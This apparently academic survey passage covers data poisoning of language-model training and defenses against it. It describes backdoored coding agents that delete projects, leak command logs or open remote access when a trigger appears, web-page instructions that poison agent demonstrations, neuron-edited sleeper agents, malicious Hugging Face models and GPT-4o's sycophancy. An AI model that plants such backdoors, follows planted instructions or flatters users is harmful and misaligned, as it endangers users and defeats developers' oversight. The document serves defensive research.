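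Some evidence suggests that learning from user feedback can have unwanted effects on a deployed model. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic, or too eager to please. The change was accidental, so it does not show that attackers could produce a behavior of their choosing.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Websites that rank models by popular vote collect data in the same form as preference labels. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attacker who works out which model wrote which answer and then votes for a favored model. In simulations, a few thousand votes were enough to change a model's rank, even though the site has millions of votes.

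*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also relies on simulations, which used past votes to avoid corrupting the real rankings. Its researchers told Chatbot Arena about the problem in September 2024. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. These studies therefore measure how vulnerable the rankings were but don't show how often anyone rigged them.

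### Public datasets and checkpoints

ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. In related experiments from *Malice in Agentland*, the poisoned agent leaked confidential information more than 80 percent of the time when its trigger appeared.

A contributor to a public dataset can read all of it, which an annotator usually can't do. But the contributor doesn't know which models will train on the data or what other data developers will add. The other data can matter a lot. In the experiments with number lists, the same poison had no effect without the right clean data.

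An attacker who publishes a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model, has even more control than the teacher in the theory, because they choose all the data and the training method and can test the result before releasing it. The difficulty is getting people to use the model.

Microsoft published research on both routes in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which three of the same researchers worked on, studies the checkpoint route in detail. The study used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and about 2,400 clean records of an agent solving coding tasks.

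The trigger was a string of text in something the agent reads while working, such as a file, so the backdoor could activate even when the user made an ordinary request. Depending on the version, the agent then deleted the user's project, sent a record of the user's commands to the attacker or opened the computer to remote access.

The backdoor needed many poisoned records to work on unfamiliar software projects. Syros and colleagues tested only one version at low rates, and it never worked on such projects with 10 or fewer poisoned records per 100 clean ones, or at most about 240 in total. That is nearly as many as the 250 documents that were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. Across all three versions, success on unfamiliar projects was 33 to 63 percent with about 600 poisoned records and 84 to 95 percent with about 1,200. Syros and colleagues also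 added a clean counterpart for each poisoned record, so 1,200 poisoned records made up a quarter of the training data. Few contributors to a public dataset could supply that large a share, but someone training their own checkpoint can.

On tasks similar to the training data, the backdoor's success rate was already at least 86 percent with 600 poisoned records. An attacker who tested the backdoor only on such tasks would overestimate how well it worked on other tasks.

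Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have deterred users, so Syros and colleagues trained them further with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table gives the average scores on two coding benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Before poisoning | After poisoning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
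| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The backdoor survived this training almost unchanged, with a final success rate of 96 percent in the smaller model and 84 percent in the larger one. Syros and colleagues say that the training recovered most or all of the lost performance. This is true of the smaller model, but it is true of the larger one only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded.

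On unfamiliar projects, the attack depended on poisoned records that showed the model acknowledging the trigger in its written reasoning. Without these acknowledgments, the success rate fell to 1 percent or less. A user who read the reasoning might therefore notice the attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other work suggesting that attackers could learn to hide it.

All of this was a laboratory demonstration. Syros and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments and did not release the models or test them on real users.

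An attacker who publishes model checkpoints may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by directly editing fewer than ten neurons and reports that advanced AI agents could detect the edits. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that Microsoft had not seen this technique in use. That statement is about edited weights, so it doesn't show how common poisoned datasets are.

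### Training on the output of other models

Developers often have a larger model write the examples that a smaller one learns from. Syros and colleagues, for example, used a much larger Qwen model to produce their clean records. Someone who secretly controlled the larger model could poison everything it wrote. The developer would still choose the prompts and could discard some of the answers, but the German backdoor shows that a trait can pass through data that looks harmless.

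An attacker can also influence a model without controlling it, by putting instructions on a web page that an agent might visit while producing training examples. If the agent follows the instructions, the record of its actions becomes a poisoned demonstration. *Malice in Agentland* calls this environment poisoning and reports that it worked in experiments on two agent benchmarks.

This attacker has much less control than the teacher in the theory. The agent has to visit the page and obey the instructions, and the developer has to keep the record. The attacker can't see any of this, so they can't tell how many poisoned examples have reached the dataset. Putting the instructions on more pages would help, but would also give other people more chances to find them.

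### Malicious models found in autumn 2026

Attackers published malicious models in autumn 2026, mainly on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of about 3.27 million model repositories that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers inside the model files. A later change to the chat template, the text that surrounds each prompt, made the model print the command for unpacking the program. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which don't show that the program ran.

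Other cases also involved ordinary malware. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026), an article on a Russian security site, describes fake copies of popular models that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model that stole passwords and other credentials. An AI agent built the fake model, which stole the agent's own data first. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of real victims.

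These incidents show that attackers use model-sharing sites and that some people download what those attackers publish, but none is a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning preference or demonstration data. The incidents may also help explain why attackers would not bother with poisoned data, because anyone who can persuade a user to run a malicious file can take over the computer without training a model.

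### Why attacks might go unreported

A successful backdoor is hard to find because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, the model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Syros and colleagues made some of their backdoors more selective by linking them to one coding program. When they ran the models in that program, the backdoor worked 63 percent of the time in the smaller model and 95 percent in the larger one, but it never worked in a different program. Someone testing the model in the wrong program would have missed the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

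Even when someone discovers an attack, the public may not hear about it. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, notes that victims are reluctant to admit they were compromised and attackers have no reason to publicize their attacks. AI companies also rarely publish the feedback they train on, so outsiders can't check it for poisoned data.

A lack of public reports of poisoning is stronger evidence against an attack when an attack would be more likely to become public. Suppose someone puts the chance that an attacker has poisoned a widely used model at 20 percent. If the public would hear about such an attack only 5 percent of the time, the lack of reports should lower this estimate to about 19 percent. If the public would hear about it half the time, the estimate should fall to about 11 percent.

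Users are more likely to notice an attack without a trigger, because it changes the answers they ordinarily see. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against large, general changes in behavior than against backdoors. But people may notice a change without learning its cause. For example, users could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, but they could not have ruled out a deliberate poisoning campaign without access to the training data.

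## Learners and defenses that assume a helpful or merely careless teacher

Most people who contribute training data are probably honest, so it can make sense for learners to rely on their honesty. Some learners assume that whoever chose the examples wanted to help, and they draw conclusions from which examples were chosen. Many defenses against bad labels assume that the errors are accidents. Both assumptions can improve learning when they are true, but an attacker can exploit either one.

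### Drawing conclusions from the choice of examples

What a learner should conclude from an example depends on how someone picked it. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) illustrates this with a person labeling objects in a room. If the person picks an object at random and says it isn't a cat, the learner learns only about that object. If the person picks at random from the cats, the learner also gets evidence about how many things count as cats, because any particular cat is more likely to come up when there are few of them. A teacher instead picks the examples that will help the learner most. A learner who knows this can ask why the teacher chose these examples over others, which is called pedagogical inference.

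In a simple version of the model, a teacher who has concept h in mind shows data d with a probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in h:

P(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d).

The learner then applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's choice, so its new belief in h is proportional to P(d | h) times its prior belief. The teacher's and learner's calculations depend on each other, so the model starts from a literal learner, who considers only whether the labels are true. Shafto and colleagues found that people taught and learned simple concepts much as their model predicts.

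In the cutoff task, suppose a teacher shows that 0.1 is negative and 0.9 is positive. A literal learner concludes only that the cutoff lies between them. A learner who assumes that the teacher is helpful and has placed the examples at equal distances from the cutoff infers that it is 0.5. If the cutoff is really 0.2, this learner will misclassify every number between 0.2 and 0.5, even though both labels were true. By choosing other correctly labeled pairs, a hostile teacher could make the learner infer almost any cutoff from 0.1 to 0.6.

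A literal learner who had to name a single number might also say 0.5, but would treat this as a guess. Unlike the trusting learner, it would then have a reason to ask for the label of 0.5, which would narrow the interval to between 0.1 and 0.5.

The trusting learner's mistake depends on the assumption about equal distances. If we drop that assumption and treat all cutoffs as equally likely beforehand, the simple model makes cutoffs near 0.1 and 0.9 about twice as likely as 0.5. A teacher with a cutoff in the middle has more good pairs to choose from, so it is less likely to choose this pair. A helpful teacher would also rarely leave such a wide gap, so a learner that allows for hostile teachers should treat the gap as a warning.

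The attack doesn't always need an extra assumption. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and learns from a demonstration whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, people who are simply going somewhere take either route equally often, but a person who wants to teach the robot always crosses the grass.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that grass is fine, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers its estimate to 33 percent. A robot that assumes it is watching a teacher becomes certain that grass is off limits. An attacker who wants to keep the robot off the grass therefore needs one demonstration if the robot assumes a teacher, but seven to get a literal robot's estimate below 1 percent.

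The literal robot also recovers more easily. It needs to see only one honest walk across the grass to learn that grass is fine, however many times it has seen people take the pavement. The trusting robot cannot explain seeing both, because it assumes that a teacher takes the pavement only if grass is off limits and crosses the grass only if grass is fine.

### A game with no hostile player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar idea to describe how a robot could learn what a person wants. The human and the robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. The human has a reason to teach because a robot that understands the reward will earn more of it for both.

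In their example, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.55 to the human and a staple 0.45. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.10. A robot that expects this behavior can infer only that paperclips are worth more than staples. If it considers all such values equally likely, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 49.5. A human who wants to teach makes one of each, worth 1.00, which is 0.10 less than two paperclips. A robot that expects teaching infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 0.50 more than 90 paperclips.

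Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.9 to the user and a staple 0.1, and an attacker takes the user's place in the first round and makes two staples. The robot will then make 90 staples, worth 9 to the user, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would make the same mistake. But the cooperative game has no player with a different goal, so even a robot that plays it perfectly doesn't account for the possibility that an attacker made the staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the game could be extended to groups of people with competing objectives.

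The game can also be unrealistic when nobody is hostile. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the game assumes users have direct access to their own reward function, although people are usually not very aware of all their preferences.

### How people actually teach

Milli and Dragan prove that when a human and a robot share a goal, a robot that trusts a human who isn't teaching never does better than a robot that takes a teacher literally. Teaching a literal robot cannot lower the shared payoff, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as a response that does at least as well as not teaching. The literal robot is also, by definition, the best partner for a human who isn't teaching, so replacing it with a trusting robot cannot help. The theorem doesn't cover hostile teachers, but it suggests that trust is the riskier assumption even when the teacher isn't hostile.

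They then tested both kinds of robot on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each person moved through a grid with tiles in three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a penalty. Some participants knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that their bonus would depend on the learner's score. The literal robot identified the safe colors at least as well as the trusting one, even when people were trying to teach.

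One reason is that only 70 percent of the people who were supposed to teach behaved more like the model's teacher than like someone acting for themselves. Real people must also differ from the model in other ways, because in simulations with the same mixture the trusting robot was still right 90 percent of the time and did better than the literal one.

People also find it hard to teach through rewards. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked people to train a simulated dog to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. The dog started next to its door, so the teacher first had to encourage it to walk away. An optimal teacher needs 11 steps on average, regardless of the dog's learning rate or how much it values future rewards.

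The participants had up to 40 steps. They succeeded 51 percent of the time with the easiest dog, which learned quickly and gave no weight to future rewards. Their successful attempts with this dog took about 21 steps. With a dog that gave future rewards a lot of weight, they succeeded only 22 to 25 percent of the time.

An attacker who poisons data by hand will therefore probably do much worse than the optimal attacker in the theory, but one who computes the attack may come close. This is a problem for a learner designed for well-chosen examples, because an attacker with the right software may supply examples that fit that design better than an honest person's do.

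### Correcting for random errors

The other assumption is that wrong labels are accidents. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each preference label has the same probability ε of being reversed, independently of the others, and that the developer knows ε. With L(w, l) for the ordinary DPO loss on a label that prefers w to l, their corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

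If ε is below one half, the average of this loss over all the ways the labels could flip equals the loss on the clean labels.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and 30 percent of the labels then flip at random. On average, A keeps 63 of its votes and gains 3 of B's, for a total of 66. With ε = 0.3, the formula counts each vote as 1.75 votes for the answer it names and −0.75 votes for the other one. A's corrected total is 66 × 1.75 − 34 × 0.75 = 90, the same as before the flips.

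Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies whose comparisons cover the features well enough, the error in the learned parameters still shrinks toward zero as the data grow. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the bound on this error by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data for the same accuracy. This is 6.25 times as much when 30 percent of the labels are flipped and 25 times as much when 40 percent are.

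In a test of the method, GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, was trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40 percent of the labels flipped at random. A separate model scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels.

Label smoothing is an older method that also allows for wrong labels. It uses the loss (1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w), which discourages the model from becoming too confident in any label. In the same test it scored 0.83, worse than ordinary DPO. In RLHF, however, it raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, though the corrected loss raised it to 0.94.

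### Why chosen flips escape the correction

Random flips weaken the effect of the clean labels by a predictable amount on average. The corrected loss cancels this average effect and leaves only random variation, which is small compared with what an attacker could do. Each flip shifts the gradient of log-linear DPO by a fixed amount. If 200 shifts of length 1 point in random directions, they mostly cancel and their sum has a length of about √200, or 14, whereas an attacker who chooses flips whose shifts all point the same way gets a sum of length 200. With 20,000 flips, the lengths are about 141 and 20,000. The shifts from real comparisons rarely align perfectly, but an attacker only needs them to align much better than chance.

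The correction also increases the effect of each flip. With ε = 0.3, a flip shifts the gradient 2.5 times as far as in ordinary DPO. At the same ε, label smoothing reduces the shift to 0.4 times its size in ordinary DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes harder in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, but this is harmless on average if the flips are random.

Suppose a dataset has ten questions with 100 votes each, and A leads 90 to 10 on all of them. An attacker flips 300 votes, or 30 percent of the total, by taking 60 from A on each of five questions. The table compares this with random flips, using ε = 0.3 for both methods.

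| Type of question | Votes for A in the data | After label smoothing | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question, random flips | 66 | 56 | 90 |
| Attacked question | 30 | 42 | 0 |
| Question the attacker left alone | 90 | 66 | 150 |

On the attacked questions, the correction turns a 70 to 30 lead for B into a unanimous vote for B. On the others, it compensates for flips that never happened, giving A 150 votes and B −50. No finite difference in reward between A and B best fits either set of totals, so without a separate penalty, training keeps increasing the difference for as long as it runs.

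Label smoothing weakens the attack and the honest votes equally. With either smoothing or correction, the attacker still needs 41 flips to put B ahead on a single question, because the original, smoothed and corrected totals all cross 50 at the same point.

### Filters that rely on agreement

An agreement filter removes or discounts labels to which a model assigns low probability. DR-DPO is a soft version that gives less weight to comparisons the model fits badly. At the setting Yang and colleagues tested, a label's weight is proportional to the probability the current model gives it, so a label with a probability of 90 percent counts nine times as much as one with a probability of 10 percent.

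This filter can help if the model has learned mostly from clean labels. But if poisoned labels outnumber honest ones on some topic, the model learns to predict the poisoned labels, and the filter discounts the honest ones instead. The filter may also do little against a backdoor, because clean data without the trigger don't contradict it. Even with a clean reward model, a strict filter would discard many honest labels, about 27 percent in Anthropic's data.

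Yang and colleagues tested these methods on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using log-linear policies and flipping 30 percent of the labels. They measured how far each policy was from the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest individual effects | Flips chosen to reach a target policy |
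|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected loss, ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

The corrected loss reduced the distance by about three quarters when the flips were random, but nearly quadrupled it when the flips were chosen to reach a target, even though Yang and colleagues had given the loss the correct flip rate. DR-DPO was worse than ordinary DPO in all three tests. Yang and colleagues did not test label smoothing.

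These results show that a defense against random errors can make a deliberate attack worse, but the size of the effect may not carry over to real training. Yang and colleagues describe 30 percent as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of how common attacks are. The policies used fixed features, and distance from the clean policy doesn't measure how harmful the answers are.

A developer would also have to estimate the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means checking different values against labels held out from training. If the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels, the attacker may have flipped some of them too.

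### What suspicion costs

There is still a good case for methods that assume random errors. The corrected loss uses the same probabilities as ordinary DPO, so it adds almost no computation. Honest mistakes and ambiguous comparisons do occur in preference data, whereas no poisoning of such data was confirmed in the case of the malicious models found in autumn 2026. In another test, Chowdhury and colleagues used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, with ε set to 0.1, and measured how often a model's answers beat the ones annotators had preferred. The corrected loss improved Llama 2's win rate over the starting model by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO and 39 percent for label smoothing.

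Trusting a teacher also has benefits. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared the cooperative game with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated cooking task. The cooperative solutions had higher value because the human signaled which recipe they wanted and the robot expected those signals. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found that when people teach text patterns by example, their examples form clusters that an algorithm can use to learn better.

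A learner that doesn't assume its labels are correct can need many more examples. In the cutoff task, two examples are enough if the learner assumes every label is correct. If it allows for up to ten false labels, it needs 11 negative examples just below the cutoff and 11 positive ones just above it to be sure where the cutoff is.

A learner loses different things by dropping each of the two assumptions. If it stops assuming that its teacher is helpful, it can still believe the labels, but it can no longer learn from the teacher's choice of examples. In the grass example, it needs seven demonstrations to become nearly certain of what a trusting robot would infer from one. With real people, the loss may be small, since Milli and Dragan's literal robot did at least as well as the trusting one.

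When an attacker chooses which labels to flip, so that errors are no longer random, no formula based only on the flip rate can recover the clean loss. The developer instead has to limit the damage that the worst set of flips could do, which can mean discarding honest labels. Trim-K takes this approach. In Yang and colleagues' test with random flips, it ended up 0.039 from the clean policy, barely closer than ordinary DPO and about four times as far as the policy trained with the corrected loss.

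## Defenses built against deliberately chosen data

A defense against a deliberate attacker has to work against the worst changes the attacker could make, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. Some defenses have been proven to do this. Others depend on something the attacker can't change or doesn't know, such as a small set of verified examples.

### Dropping the comparisons that could do the most damage

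Trim-K, which Yang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, removes the K comparisons where flipping the label would move the gradient of log-linear DPO the furthest. K is the largest number of labels the developer assumes the attacker has flipped. A flip moves the gradient by β times the length of the difference between the two responses' features. It reverses the direction of this difference but doesn't change its length, so the developer can choose which comparisons to remove without guessing which ones the attacker flipped.

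An attacker who writes the responses can change this ranking because the scores depend on them, but one who only flips labels can't, even with full knowledge of the method.

Trim-K can introduce errors in two ways. Dropping honest comparisons changes what the model learns, and some flipped labels may be among the comparisons that remain. Yang and colleagues bound the two effects separately. If N is the number of comparisons, T the total score of the K dropped ones, and δ the highest score among the rest, then

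change in the gradient from trimming ≤ (Kδ + T)/N,

change in the gradient from surviving flips ≤ Kδ/(N − K).

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and K is 100. The 100 highest scores average 1.5, and the next highest is 0.5. Trimming can then move the gradient by at most 0.2, and the surviving flips can move it by at most another 0.056, for a total of 0.256. With no defense, the worst 100 flips could move the gradient by at most T/N, or 0.15. The bound for Trim-K is always higher than T/N because it includes T/N as one of its terms.

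The bounds therefore don't show that trimming helps in the worst case, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that it helps against every attack. It helps most when the dropped comparisons carry much the same information as the others. The effect of trimming is then close to zero, and only the 0.056 remains. A developer can't check directly whether this condition holds, because it depends on the clean labels.

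If training stays within a limited region around the reference policy, the final parameters differ from those of clean DPO by at most the total change in the gradient divided by μ, where μ measures the curvature of the loss. If μ is 0.01, a change of 0.056 allows a difference of 5.6. A penalty for leaving the reference policy increases the curvature, but it also limits how much the model can learn from clean data.

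Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison and gives less weight to those with high scores. In the main test, where K was 48,000, the comparison with the highest score had 9 percent of its normal weight. One halfway down the top 48,000 had 30 percent, and the last had almost its full weight. This version loses less information from honest comparisons but lets more of the attack through.

### Tests of trimming

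The main test was the earlier one, with 160,000 comparisons and 30 percent of the labels flipped. The table again gives each policy's distance from the clean policy, so lower numbers are better. The penalty is for moving away from the reference policy.

| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest individual effects | Flips chosen to reach a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
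| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K worked best when the attacker flipped the labels with the largest individual effects, because it then dropped exactly the flipped comparisons. The remaining shortfall of 0.018 comes from losing 30 percent of the data. Trim-K had the same shortfall when there was no attack but the developer still expected 48,000 flips, while the soft version's shortfall was only 0.007.

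Against the targeted attack, Trim-K without a penalty performed worse than no defense. It removed only 42 percent of the flipped comparisons, and the other comparisons it removed had not been flipped. Most of the improvement against this attack came from the penalty alone.

The design of the test also favors staying near the reference policy. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean policy, with the reference policy halfway between them. Training started at the reference policy, about 20.2 from the clean policy in parameter distance. The best version of Trim-K, which used the penalty, ended 21.2 away, so by this measure training brought it no closer to the clean policy.

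Yang and colleagues also ran the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty stayed much closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO did on all three, but only slightly closer than the penalty alone. On the Stanford data, the distance was 0.039 for Trim-K with the penalty, 0.110 for ordinary DPO and 0.043 for the penalty alone. With 5 percent flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack. Trim-K with the penalty was 0.030 from the clean policy on the Stanford data, twice as far as ordinary DPO, and the pattern was the same on the other two datasets. A 5 percent attack is already large, so a developer who used this defense routinely would probably lose more than they gained.

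A developer also has to guess K. In another test on the same datasets, the attacker flipped 20 percent of the labels while the developer's guess ranged from 0 to 32 percent. Every guess gave a better result than ordinary DPO when the developer used the penalty. Trimming without the penalty usually made the result worse, especially when the guess was high. On Anthropic's data, the distance rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 when the developer dropped 32 percent.

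Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing the results with a clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have. Only 15 of the 36 choices were at least 20 percent, the minimum the guarantee requires. The K that works best in practice can therefore be too low for the proof to apply.

The proof also applies only to log-linear policies. In a preliminary test with a small neural network on fixed features, the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.213 to 0.141, and Trim-K with the penalty reduced it to 0.115. The scores change as such a network learns, and recalculating them every 500 steps lowered the distance further, to 0.106.

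### Choosing a policy that is safe under many rewards

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who can change both the labels and the recorded behavior in a fraction ε of the comparisons. Its guarantees also cover deliberate attacks, although Yang and colleagues list it among methods for random noise and changes in the data.

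The learner in this method keeps a set of reward functions that are plausible given the data and the possible corruption, rather than settling on one. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set. For example, if one policy is worth between 4 and 6 and another between 1 and 9, the learner picks the first.

Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. The limits hold for any corruption of a fraction ε of the data, even if the attacker knows the method. When the data cover the possible situations well, the loss is nearly proportional to ε. With weaker coverage, it shrinks only as a root of ε, which can be much larger, as the square root of 1 percent is 10 percent. Collecting more data does not remove this loss if the attacker can corrupt the same share of it.

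The guarantee covers average reward, so it is weak against backdoors. A policy that behaves badly only when a rare trigger appears can still have a nearly perfect average. Trim-K's guarantee limits how far the policy can move on any single prompt, including one with a trigger, but it holds only for log-linear policies and only against label flips.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

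In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding a poisoned example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

If 100 classifiers vote 70 to 30 for an answer, each changed vote reduces the lead by two. After 19 changes the vote is 51 to 49, and the 20th produces a tie. Inserting 19 examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. The attacker may know how examples are assigned and send each poisoned one to a different classifier's training data, but the calculation already assumes this.

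The guarantee varies by input because it depends on the size of the lead. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. On the harder CIFAR-10 pictures, they could guarantee the same share against only nine inserted examples. Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger lead, but each classifier then has less data and makes more mistakes.

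This defense is much harder to use with a large language model. Each of 100 models would learn from 1 percent of the data, and all of them would have to run to answer one prompt. Two models also rarely write the same answer, so a vote would often have no winner. They could vote on one word at a time, but each word affects the ones after it, so the attacker would only have to change one word where the vote was close. If the models all started from the same pretrained model, the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data.

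Reward models are better suited to voting because they can choose between two given answers. But RLHF relies on thousands of such choices, and the attacker could concentrate on the closest ones.

Voting might still protect against far more poison than the proof guarantees. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. If a developer split 100,000 examples among 100 models, which then voted on whether to answer in German, an attacker would need roughly 51 times 50 poisoned examples, or about 2,550, to win 51 votes. The proof could guarantee safety against at most 49 poisoned examples, even if the clean vote were unanimous. The 2,550 estimate assumes each model would be as hard to poison as the one in the experiment.

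### How much poison the best defense could tolerate

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if a task takes n clean examples to learn accurately, even the best learner can tolerate only N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor.

If n examples are enough to train an accurate model, N examples can be split into separate sets to train N/n models, which then vote on each prediction. Each poisoned example can affect only one vote, and an attacker has to change a substantial share of the votes, so this defense should tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n. It is harder to show that no other method can do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove this for several specific problems, including memorizing separate facts and telling apart two classes with bell-shaped distributions, but leave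 the general statement as a conjecture.

Suppose a learner has to memorize the labels of 1,000 unrelated items, and the training set has 100,000 random examples. Each item appears about 100 times, so if an attacker adds slightly more than 100 false labels for one item, they outnumber the true ones. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to see a particular item, so N/n is also about 100.

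The conjecture uses the number of random examples needed to learn a task, which can be very different from the teaching dimension, the number of chosen examples needed. In the cutoff task, learning the cutoff to within 0.2 takes about five random examples. With 1,000 clean examples, N/n is therefore about 200, the same as the number of poisoned examples needed earlier to move the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7. The teaching dimension, which is two here, doesn't predict this number because it doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

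A large teaching dimension can even make a task easier to poison. If a learner has to get every item right, any random sample large enough to learn from must also be a teaching set. A concept with a large teaching dimension then needs a large n, which lowers N/n. This doesn't apply if the learner may make some errors. A learner can learn Goldman and Kearns's all-positive concept fairly accurately from a few random examples, although a teacher has to show every item to rule out all the alternatives.

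The small, nearly constant poison counts in language models don't contradict the conjecture, because it describes the best possible learner and ordinary training may tolerate much less poison. The conjecture also suggests improving defenses by finding learners that need fewer examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training the voting classifiers on both the original images and altered copies. This doubled the number of poisoned examples the classifiers were guaranteed to withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

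### Checking the data against trusted examples

A developer may be able to verify a few examples, even if there are too few to train on. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) use such examples to adapt the attacker's two-level problem for defense. They look for the smallest set of label changes that would make the retrained model classify the trusted examples correctly, and flag those labels for a person to check. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they solve a continuous approximation.

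Suppose the attacker in the cutoff task has moved the cutoff to 0.7 by adding 201 examples falsely labeled negative, just enough to outweigh 200 clean positives. A trusted positive example at 0.6 reveals the error. Correcting one of the false labels brings the cutoff back to 0.5, so the method flags only one of the 201. A person who sees that this label is false can then look for similar examples.

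If the only trusted examples are a negative at 0.3 and a positive at 0.8, the poisoned model classifies both correctly and the method flags nothing. An attacker who knows the trusted examples can choose a target consistent with all of them. Keeping them secret makes this harder but doesn't help much against a backdoor, since the trusted examples are unlikely to contain the trigger.

*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. An attacker may have altered only part of a demonstration, so the method divides each one into stages and compares each stage with trusted demonstrations. It measures how often the two include the same actions in the same situations, and also the Fréchet distance between them. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walked the other, if neither could turn back.

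A classifier uses both measures to accept or reject each stage. The method still keeps a rejected stage if it earns nearly as much reward as the trusted version, because it may show a new way to do the task well. The learner then trains a separate policy for each stage and links the policies together. Dasgupta reports that, in tests on a simple spacecraft-landing game, the method kept altered demonstrations from making the learner worse.

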